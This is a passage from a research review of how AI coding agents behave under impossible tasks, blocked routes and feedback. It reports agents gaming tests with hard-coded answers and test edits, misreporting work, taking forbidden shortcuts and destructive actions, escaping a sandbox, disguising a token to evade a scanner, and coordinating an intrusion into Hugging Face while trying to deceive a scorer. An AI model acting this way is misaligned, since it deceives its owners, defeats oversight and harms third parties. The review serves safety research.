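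Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three models review the transcripts of those 86 runs. One of the reviewers, Kimi K2.6, was also among the ten models tested. The reviewers found evidence of a shortcut in 83 runs, and the other three look like scoring errors. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document about the limits before taking the shortcut. Most of these agents therefore had the relevant rules in their history, although opening a document doesn't prove that the model understood it.

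Some closing messages would have misled the owner. Gemini 3 Flash described one transfer as "finance-approved" when nobody had approved it. The researchers don't treat this as proof of deliberate deception, but an owner who relied on the message would not have known that anything needed checking.

### An impossible repair and a false claim of permission

In the budget job, an agent could report the shortfall and leave the decision to someone else. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) examined a similar choice in software repair and added messages that seemed to make the forbidden action acceptable. Its seven tasks came from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict what the agent is asked to do. Each program had a real bug that the agent could fix and a protected test that no correct repair could pass. The system prompt forbade changing the tests.

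The agent's opening message always explained the contradiction and mentioned that altering the tests was an out-of-scope option. Unlike in *Instrumental Choices*, then, the agent didn't have to discover the shortcut. There were four versions of this message:

- Nothing further.
- A report that another agent had altered the tests and received no penalty.
- A report that another agent had altered the tests, and that the change had been blocked and reverted as a violation.
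- A false claim, signed "principal", that a human had cleared the agent to modify the tests for this task.

Zhang also varied the instructions and the tools. The "strict" prompt stated in detail what was out of scope, while another prompt kept the benchmark's own wording. With limited tools, the agent had to write out each edit as a patch in a set format. With open tools, it had a shell, Python and a direct text editor. These are the runs with a protected edit after the false claim:

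| Model | Strict prompt, limited tools | Strict prompt, open tools | Benchmark wording, limited tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 7 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 |

Agents made three edits to protected content in 202 runs across all four messages, and all three followed the false claim. Gemini undid its edit on the next turn, so someone who checked only the final files would have missed it.

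### Did easier editing make the difference?

Sol made the edit in 0 of 7 runs with limited tools and 2 of 7 with open ones, which suggests that a model is more likely to act on a doubtful permission when acting is easy, but the evidence is weak. If the tools made no difference, both edits would still fall in the same group of seven runs nearly half the time (Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.46). Zhang also counted runs in which Sol seriously considered the edit, and found 1 of 7 with limited tools and 5 of 7 with open ones. That gap is larger but could still be chance (p ≈ 0.10), and it depends on someone's reading of the transcripts.

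The comparison has other problems. The runs with limited tools came from an archived baseline, which Zhang uses only descriptively. The open tools also gave the agent abilities beyond easier editing, and in one run Sol used the network to fetch the official repair before it edited the test.

The prompts also differed. The one for limited tools described the patch tool as being for permitted source edits only, so Sol may have believed the tool couldn't change a test. A cleaner comparison would keep the shell and the prompt the same and vary only how much work an edit takes.

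One more protected edit occurred in 40 runs across five harder tasks, all with the strict prompt and open tools. Zhang considers this edit consistent with Sol's behaviour in the main experiment. It adds little evidence that easier editing makes a difference, because none of the harder runs used the limited tools.

### When should an agent believe a claim of permission?

Zhang treats accepting the false claim as a failure because the rule against editing tests was in the system prompt, which outranks the user's message. Fable rejected the claim because its source couldn't override that rule, and Gemini often treated the claim as an attack. With the strict prompt and limited tools, Gemini refused outright in 5 of 7 runs.

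But owners do change their minds, and they usually say so in a message. Zhang's claim was in the user's first message and specified the exact action it allowed. Its form resembles that of an approval that can clear a block in Claude Code's auto mode. The agent had reason to doubt the claim, because it contradicted a standing rule and came with nothing to verify it. Even so, Sol may have trusted the user too readily when it made the two edits, rather than using the claim as an excuse.

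The study also has no condition in which the permission is genuine. A model that rejected every claim of permission would get a perfect score, but it would be frustrating to work with. To distinguish judgement from stubbornness, a study would have to mix false claims with real ones that the agent can check, and count both the false claims it accepts and the real ones it rejects.

An owner can avoid much of this problem by putting permissions where a message can't change them. If the harness had made the test files read-only, a false claim could still have persuaded the model to attempt the edit, but the attempt would probably have failed.

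### Reports about other agents

Telling the agent that another agent had altered the tests had no visible effect on whether it made protected edits. It made none in 104 runs, whether or not the message said that the change had been reversed as a violation. Since no agent copied the edit even when it went unpunished, the experiment couldn't show whether punishment deters such edits.

The strict prompt included an instruction never to treat another agent's behaviour as authorisation, which makes this result less surprising. Only 30 of the 104 runs used the benchmark's wording, which contains no such instruction. The model made no edits in those 30 runs, but that is still compatible with a true edit rate of up to about 10%.

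Zhang also ran teams of three agents that shared a repository and a message board. After an initial welcome note, the agents wrote everything on the board. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others typically checked the code or the test before acting on it. In one run, Sol found the contradiction. Fable verified it, told the others to leave the tests alone and reported the problem to a human. Gemini checked again before finishing.

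Mixed teams of Sol, Fable and Gemini diagnosed the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three Sols. Zhang suggests that the models complement each other, but the gap could be chance (p ≈ 0.13). Fable may also simply be better at this task, which would help the mixed teams, and there were no teams of three Fables to test that. No one planted messages on the boards arguing for changing the tests, so these runs don't show how the models would respond to pressure from other models.

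### Asking, reporting and stopping

An agent that can't finish a job properly needs some other way to end it. It can ask a question, report the problem or stop. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested what happens when such an exit becomes more prominent. They took the two Gemini models and the three jobs with the most shortcuts, blocked the official route again, and tried three changes separately. One was a reminder to report blocked routes and not take forbidden shortcuts. Another was an explicit limit for the particular job, written into the prompt. The last was a tool for reporting a blocked route, which counted as completing the job if the agent had tried the official route first. These are the runs with a shortcut:

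| Change | Both models | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 18 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Reminder | 4 of 18 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Explicit limit | 4 of 18 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Reporting tool | 4 of 18 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The drop from 13 to 4 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.007), although repeated runs of three jobs aren't fully independent. The effect was much clearer for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Flash. The researchers also chose the models and jobs with the most room for improvement, so other agents would probably show a smaller drop.

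The reporting tool prevented no more shortcuts than a sentence did, but it changed how runs without a shortcut ended. With the tool, 14 of 18 runs ended in an accepted report that the route was blocked. With the reminder or the explicit limit, most such runs just ended with the job incomplete. The reports would be more useful to an owner with many agents, because they are recorded and show which jobs need a decision.

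A reporting tool doesn't help if the agent takes the shortcut first. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro overrode the maintenance limit, finished the rollout and only then filed a report. In the budget job, the agent never used the reporting tool in runs where it took the shortcut. The transfer fixed the shortfall immediately, while a report would have left it in place.

The wording of the instructions can also determine whether an agent escalates a problem or simply stops. In every run of Zhang's study, the agent could ask for clarification, escalate to a human, defer, refuse or stop. With the strict prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 escalated in all 53 runs. With the benchmark's instruction to stop if it found a flawed test, it escalated in only 6 of 28 runs and tended to stop directly instead.

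Fable made no protected edit with either prompt, so a count of violations would miss a difference that matters to an owner. An agent that escalates asks someone to deal with the contradictory test, whereas one that just stops may leave the owner to find out why. The instruction to stop was probably written to prevent cheating, but it seems to have also discouraged reporting.

Exits were available in all of Zhang's runs, so the study can't show how many more protected edits there would have been without them. This matters because some product settings make exits harder to use. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode, meant for unattended jobs, denies the question tool and every call that would need a person's approval. The agent can still explain the problem in its closing message, but only by ending the job unfinished.

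An easier way to report problems could also lead agents to give up on work they could have finished. The follow-up with the Gemini models offered the reporting tool only when the official route was blocked, so a report was always a reasonable answer. In the main experiment, agents completed 98.9% of the jobs whose official route was open. Offering the tool in those jobs would show how often agents report a problem instead of finishing.

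## Feedback from tests, errors and other agents

The harness may refuse an agent's action, but most results are more routine, such as a failed test, an error message or a reply from another agent. Each result becomes part of the history and can change what the model does next.

*Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (2026) uses this effect deliberately. Its prompts contain ideas from earlier attempts at a problem, each tagged 1 if the attempt was correct and 0 if not, so the model can learn from them without further training. A coding agent's history works similarly, except that the tags come from a test suite, which may be wrong.

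### From a failed test to a misleading pass

In one of the tasks that Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave to coding agents, a function has to count the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by $k$ and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with $k = 3$, there are two such numbers, 12 and 18. The researchers changed the test so that it passes only if the function returns 3. Here is a hypothetical run:

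| Attempt | What the agent does | Result added to the history | Fits the description? | Passes the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes a correct function | One failure: expected 3, got 2 | Yes | No |
| 2 | Rewrites the count another way | The same failure | Yes | No |
| 3 | Adds a line that returns 3 for this one input | All tests pass | No | Yes |

After the first failure, the agent will probably look for a bug rather than stop. There isn't one, so the second attempt fails in the same way. Since another rewrite now looks unpromising, the remaining options are to question the test, edit it or add a special case for one input. The aim that best explains the agent's actions has narrowed from writing the function to getting rid of one error message, the kind of shift Pickering described. Once the special case makes the test pass, the agent has little reason to look again and writes its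 closing message.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses $R$ for the reward people want and $\hat{R}$ for the measure a system optimises instead. If both can only be 0 or 1, the first two attempts have $R = 1$ and $\hat{R} = 0$. The third attempt made the program wrong but raised the score, so it has $R = 0$ and $\hat{R} = 1$.

### How ImpossibleBench makes tasks impossible

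Zhong and colleagues took two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench (a set of self-contained programming problems), and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" change alters the expected answer in a single test, as in the example above. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer. Either way, a correct program fails, so the researchers could use the pass rate as the cheating rate without interpreting the agent's behaviour.

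Automatically written tests can be faulty, so for SWE-bench the researchers ran each altered test on both the official repair and the unrepaired program, and discarded the test if either one passed. They couldn't do this for LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions. The final set has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, each in both versions.

In the main experiments, agents could submit up to ten times and learned after each submission what had failed. Their instructions forbade editing the tests and told them to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. GPT-5, the best performer of the eight models tested, still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

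Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote special cases, made the program count its own calls so that the same input could give different answers, or redefined equality so that a comparison always succeeded. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

### What raised and lowered the cheating rate

The researchers then varied the instructions, the agents' access to the tests and the feedback they received. These are the changes for which they report rates:

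| Change | Conflicting tasks from | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loose to strict instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5: 92% → 1% |
| Loose to strict instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5: 66% → 54%; Claude Opus 4.1: 55% → 50% |
| One submission to several | SWE-bench | Average of all models: 33% → 38% |
| No way to abort to an abort option | SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54% → 9%; o3: 49% → 12% |

The LiveCodeBench tasks had four versions of the instructions, all of which forbade editing the tests. The loosest told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. The next left out "pass all tests", yet GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of tasks. The models could still see the tests and received an error report after each failed submission. This suggests that feedback can give an agent a goal that nobody has stated, although the models may also have learned in training that people usually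 want tests to pass.

The strict version told the model to stop if it found a flawed test instead of fitting the code to it. This made clear what the owner wanted when the tests and the description disagreed, so part of the drop in cheating may come from removing an ambiguity rather than from making the models more honest.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but made agents worse at the original tasks because they had less information. Read-only tests avoided this drop in performance and worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, though agents could still write special cases to pass them. The researchers restored any edited tests before scoring, so the result shows which cheats still worked but not how often agents tried to edit a test.

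Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate by 5 points. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. But further submissions also let a model retry a cheat it executed badly, so the cheating rate could rise even if models were no more willing to cheat.

The abort option let an agent end the run by submitting a set phrase that asked for human help. In the main experiment, the harness required a fixed number of turns and kept reporting failures, so an agent that followed instructions by stopping to explain would apparently have received another error. The abort option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

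### Newer models and the timing of cheats

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the LiveCodeBench tasks on three newer Claude models:

| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Sonnet's 43% on the one-off tasks isn't comparable with GPT-5's 2.9%, because Ghosh gave the agents tools and only three submissions, whereas GPT-5 had no tools. Every cheat was a special case, and a single special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests, which fits the zeros in the last column. *CheatBench* (2026), which also covers mathematical research and office work, reports that frontier models are still highly prone to cheating.

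Ghosh examined 55 cheats, including nine from runs in which the prompt announced a review, and found little evidence that repeated test failures led to cheating. Sixteen of the agents wrote the special case into their first version of the program, before running any test, and the median cheat came on the fourth turn. For a randomly chosen pair of runs, one with a cheat and one without, the probability that the cheat followed the longer streak of failures was 0.517, where 0.5 is chance. In a later set of Sonnet runs it was 0.634, but with a wide margin of error (0.455 to 0.779).

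Ghosh did not plan this analysis in advance, and nearly all the runs it compares included failures, because no correct program could pass the tests. Failing at all could still matter, even if the number of failures doesn't. But the sixteen early cheats show that an agent can cheat without failing first. It can read the test file, see the contradiction and write code to fit the tests. The contents of a file are also environmental feedback.

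Sonnet cheated less often when one sentence was added to its system prompt. On the same 60 one-off tasks, it cheated 22 times with no added sentence, 8 times when told that an AI would review the transcript, 6 times when told that a person would review the work, 6 times when told only that the session was recorded, and once when told not to special-case tests. None of these sentences much changed how many of the original tasks Sonnet solved.

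Fear of detection doesn't fully explain these results, because the sentence that mentioned no observer worked best. Ghosh also gave Sonnet a second shell and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on four tasks in that condition but wrote none of the special cases through that shell. With so few cheats, the experiment could have missed a modest shift.

The agents in these 55 runs rarely volunteered what they had done. Sonnet and Opus did not mention the special case while working in any of their 52 cheats, but when Ghosh asked for a final report, the agent disclosed it in all 55 runs. In one report, the agent explained that the tests passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". At least with these models, an owner can therefore learn a lot by asking for a final report.

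### In-context reward hacking

The misleading pass is an example of in-context reward hacking, in which a model exploits a score during a run rather than during training. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between output refinement and policy refinement. In output refinement, the model keeps revising something it has made. For example, an agent that rewrites its social media posts to attract more engagement may also make them more toxic. In policy refinement, the model changes how it does the job. For example, an agent that gets an error when paying a bill because the balance is too low may move money from another account without permission.

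The special case in the earlier example is output refinement, because the agent revised one function until it passed. An agent that looks for a way around a blocked route is refining its policy. A single question-and-answer test would miss both problems, because they appear only after the model has received a result.

Later papers use the term "in-context reward hacking" differently. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) says it arises when one model both produces and judges an answer, which leaves out agents that respond to a test suite. *COBALT* (2026) gives models incorrect tests they can't edit and applies the term when feedback from those tests leads a model to change a correct program. It found many such cases, even in the latest models.

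However, a model that changes a correct program to pass a test may simply believe the test. Ghosh's agents could say that they had hard-coded an answer. Both behaviours leave the owner with a wrong program, but a model that trusts tests too much needs a reason to doubt them, while one that knowingly writes a special case needs a reason to report the contradiction.

Selecting which attempts stay in the history can make the problem worse. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) analyses a method that keeps only the high-scoring attempts. If the scoring is wrong, the method tends to keep attempts that exploit the errors, which makes similar attempts more likely later.

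A bad lesson normally disappears when the run ends, unless the agent or its owner saves it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. But people can inspect a saved prompt, compare it with earlier versions and restore an old one, which is harder to do with a model's parameters.

### Drifting from an assigned goal

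In goal drift, an agent moves away from an objective it was given at the start. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated goal drift by putting agents under adversarial pressure to abandon their goals and by having them pursue an instrumental goal for a phase before returning to the original one. All of the agents drifted, and they drifted more after longer instrumental phases. The size of the effect varied a lot between models and system prompts.

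Newer models seem to resist direct pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested some in a simulated stock-trading job and found most of them robust even to adversarial pressure. But models often continued to drift when they were started partway through a run, with the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from its goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this. How well a model followed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks some instructions above others, was a poor predictor of whether it would drift.

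In the formula for an agent's next action, this experiment keeps the model and the stated goal fixed and replaces $h_t$ with a history the model did not produce. A record of past actions can apparently steer a model that would resist an explicit request. If an owner has a cheap model start a job and a stronger one finish it, the stronger model may therefore continue the first one's mistakes along with its work.

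It may also help explain the effect of long instrumental phases, which fill the history with actions that serve another goal. But the original instruction also moves further back in the history, so forgetting could produce the same effect. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing a long instrumental phase with the same amount of unrelated text.

### Persistence in long runs

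OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, and after an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox and used it to publish the results. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it.

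Earlier models gave up on the GitHub step, apparently because they couldn't get through the sandbox. They may have been just as willing to disregard the user's instruction and submit the results publicly, but lacked the persistence or skill to do it. OpenAI emphasises persistence, but a model that is better at finding weaknesses would also succeed more often with the same number of attempts.

In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the agent. The agent disguised the token to get past the scanner and told the user why. A specific error message helps a well-behaved agent find a permitted route, but it also shows a less well-behaved one what to evade, and it's hard to design a message that does only the first.

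OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. So some violations may come from forgetting a limit, and others, like the scanner case, from deliberately working around one.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, since each step can look acceptable when the overall outcome isn't. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only those OpenAI judged low in severity. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no rates.

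### A message board for agents

OpenAI's statement about circumvention covered internal use of that model. A week before the statement appeared, agents in one of the company's evaluations broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging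 Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Missing feedback played a large part. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce a valid flag without using the specified vulnerability. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts for cheating, so hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive that check. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, and the agents could have passed just by submitting the flag. They didn't find this out because a run ended once the agent submitted its answer.

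Agents also received feedback from one another through messages on the board, which entered their histories much as test results did and could redirect their work. After one agent on the board confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of agents there participating in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

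An agent could also treat other agents' behaviour as a reason to continue. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Zhang's *The Troy Moment*, reports of another agent's violation did not have this effect, but those reports described a single edit, while the agents here could watch hundreds of others work.

Messages also sometimes restrained agents. One agent asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the idea. But METR found few cases in which ethical concerns materially limited what agents did.

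No agent in METR's transcripts alerted a human, and a scan found only three to six that considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, or saw no easy way to do it, and others took their concerns to the board instead. A prominent tool for reporting an impossible task might have helped, as it did with the Gemini models in *Instrumental Choices*, but nobody has tested such a tool in a setting like this one.

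### Inferring motives from the logs

The logs support METR's account of what the agents did better than its account of why they did it. METR estimates that it had well over 95% of the relevant messages and a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had tampered with some tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, but all the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. The transcripts came only from agents that had used the board, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents with an impossible task behave this way in general.

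Drawing on the agents' written reasoning, METR judged that they seemed mainly motivated by learning how the scorer worked, not by stealing answers. AI analysts labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, with more than one motive allowed per agent. They labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs, and only 21 as wanting to help their peers.

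Those two leading figures are too close to show which motive mattered more. The analysts also picked a primary motive for each agent, and judged that around 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and roughly 30% in solutions or other runs. METR says the two motives are often hard to tell apart, because an agent might look at another agent's run either to copy its answer or to see how the scorer treated it.

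The analysts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and METR didn't have time to check their labels carefully. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what led to its actions. Suchman's warning about finding a strategy in a finished transcript applies here, even though these transcripts include the agent's own explanation.

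Rerunning the evaluation would give better evidence. If agents learned at the start that the scorer checked only the flag and then left Hugging Face alone, METR's explanation would be much more convincing. METR couldn't try this with the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

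## What coding agents do in real sessions

In most experiments on agents, researchers design the situation, such as a contradictory test or a blocked route, so the results can't show how often agents meet such situations in ordinary work. Logs of real sessions can help answer that question, but the answer depends on who shares their logs and what the researchers count as misbehaviour.

### Logs that developers chose to share

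*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset of coding agent sessions from programmers who installed a logging tool called Entire.io and kept the logs in public code repositories. By September 2026, the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. These programmers are early adopters who work in public, so the dataset may not represent people who use agents on a company's private code.

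The researchers used language models to label the sessions. For each kind of label, they compared several models with human experts and used the one that did best. One label marks whether a user's message pushes back against the agent's last response by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in about 46% of their prompts, and pushed back or interrupted the agent in 50.2%.

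Users may correct an agent because it broke a rule, or because they have seen the result and now want something different, so these corrections don't mean that the agent failed half the time. The labelling model gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. The scores may be too favourable, because the tool doesn't capture every session that a user gives up on. If the missing sessions made up a fifth of the total and each scored zero, the average score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

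### Seven kinds of breakdown

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what users object to, using 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies share some data. The rest, mostly from agents built into a code editor, were chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and made public.

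GPT-5.4 searched each session for breakdowns between the developer and the agent, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes out of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled what had gone wrong in each episode, and why. An episode could have more than one label, so these shares add up to more than 100%:

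| What went wrong | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a limit set by the developer | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or system | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
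| Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The table counts an episode only if the developer objected in the chat. It probably overstates how common broken rules are relative to faulty code, because developers tend to complain about broken rules but may fix small bugs without comment.

Broken limits make up a larger share of complaints at the command line than in editors, but they are less frequent per message. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per user message in editors and 0.051 at the command line. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives roughly 4.3 broken limits per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 at the command line. A command-line agent may also do more work per message, so neither the share nor the rate shows which kind of agent is better behaved.

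Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became rarer overall, but a larger share of them involved agents breaking limits or misreporting their work. The same caution applies to this trend.

### Which failures involve the surroundings?

None of the study's categories covers permissions as such. The malformed commands have the clearest link to tools. In one case, the agent joined two commands with a symbol that the user's Windows shell didn't accept.

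Missing context accounts for more of the episodes. In 11.1%, the agent acted before gathering enough information about the project, which was the most common cause of a wrong diagnosis. In another 4.3%, it lost track of something from earlier in the conversation and might, for instance, delete a file the developer had asked it to keep.

Unclear instructions were a cause in 15.4% of episodes and in 44% of those where the agent misread what the developer wanted. One developer asked for "pagination", meaning pages to click through, but the agent built a page that loaded more content as the user scrolled.

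The most common cause, at 36.5% of episodes, was failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. It applied to 74% of broken limits. But the study used this label only when no other cause explained the episode, and in a further 26.9% of episodes the labelling model couldn't determine a cause. Well over half of the episodes therefore have no real explanation, and the agent's environment may have caused some of them. If a long history or a badly described tool led the agent to ignore a rule, the episode would probably still count as a failure to follow instructions. The cause labels are also fairly unreliable, since they matched the experts' labels in only 72% of a sample.

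When agents went beyond a request, they had often misread it. For example, a user asked why one slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format, but the user wanted the whole presentation in landscape. With read-only access, the agent could still have misread the question, but it couldn't have changed the slides.

### Damage and correction

About 90% of the episodes only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's version history and deleted unsaved work. In nine of the 11, the damage affected the state of the project or systems outside it.

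In one of these cases, a developer wanted help setting up passwordless logins. The agent changed the cloud configuration, which replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed existing data. It then made further changes that would have deleted the store again. The study counts this as breaking an explicit limit, but also says the agent should have inferred the limit once the loss became visible. So the 38.3% apparently includes some limits that nobody had stated in advance.

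The conversation showed a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, while in 5.5% the developer took over and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. The last figure is low partly because the study leaves out mistakes that the agent notices and repairs before anyone complains.

Agents corrected themselves more often when the mistake was a malformed command, in about a fifth of cases (apparently counting only those with a visible resolution). Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the shell or tool often exposes the error immediately. An agent that misunderstands what the developer wants gets no such error message.

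### Evaded checks and overstated success

Users can't complain about things they don't notice, so *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research organisation Transluce, searched 8,600 sessions for two behaviours whether or not the user had objected. The sessions came partly from SWE-chat and partly from the work of Transluce's own staff.

"Overselling" means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. "Monitor evasion" means weakening or skipping a check on the work without the user's permission. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed rubric. It marked a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant (for example, the agent's reasoning showed that it knew a claim was false) or if the consequences were serious (for example, unreviewed code went live).

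| Behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The study's headline rate of around 2% for each severe behaviour applies only to the SWE-chat sessions. Across all sessions, it would be about 1.1%. A single user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half of the total. Without them, the severe evasion rate in SWE-chat would fall from 1.9% to about 1%.

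Transluce suggests that this user stands out because their projects contained explicit rules for reviewing code. Agents have more opportunities to evade checks in projects with many such rules. The rate per session therefore depends on both how often agents face a check and how often they evade one when they do. Estimating how often they evade the checks they face would require counting only sessions with a check that applied to the agent's work.

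In one severe case, a repository required another person's approval before anyone could merge code into the main branch. The agent switched off that requirement, merged its own work, and switched the requirement back on. The merge automatically deployed the code. The agent had told the user only that it was "merging now". It was not authorised to bypass the approval requirement, but its credentials evidently allowed it to do so.

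In another case, an agent had to interview a user about a planned feature and record the answers for other agents to rely on. The question tool failed, and all 16 calls returned a message that the user had answered, but no answer. Each time, the agent made up an answer and saved it as the user's decision. The user then asked where the answers had come from. A clear error message might have prevented this, but the agent still had no basis for the answers it recorded.

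The labels have several limitations. Transluce didn't measure laziness, because it is hard to prove that an agent neglected something it could easily have done. The judge often had too little of the code to assess how much a skipped test mattered. Some users seemed content with a bypass and kept giving the agent work after it overrode a rule. The rubric still counts these cases as evasion unless the user clearly authorised the bypass. It also counts bypasses that the agent disclosed, so "evasion" here doesn't always involve concealment.

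### How much users let the agent do

Permissions matter less if the user approves everything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's own records from late 2025 and early 2026 to report how people use Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

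Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

This doesn't show that experience causes the change. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 used the product very heavily. These heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start, and people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it.

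Default settings also affect how many actions a person approves. During the study, Claude Code required manual approval unless users turned it off. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, the default on most plans. The February figures predate this change, and the share of actions that a person approves has probably fallen since then, even among users whose preferences haven't changed.

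Manual approval is a weak check. In a test published by Anthropic, 1,053 paid developers used a coding agent, and one permission prompt in each session was replaced with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. People paid to work on someone else's task may be less careful than with their own files, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. But the test suggests that a user's approval is poor evidence that the user wanted the action.

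Cursor says that its Auto-review mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats, and that some of its business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked. The difference between these figures doesn't show the size of the improvement, because the first is a share of chats and the second is a share of actions.

### How often the agent stops to ask

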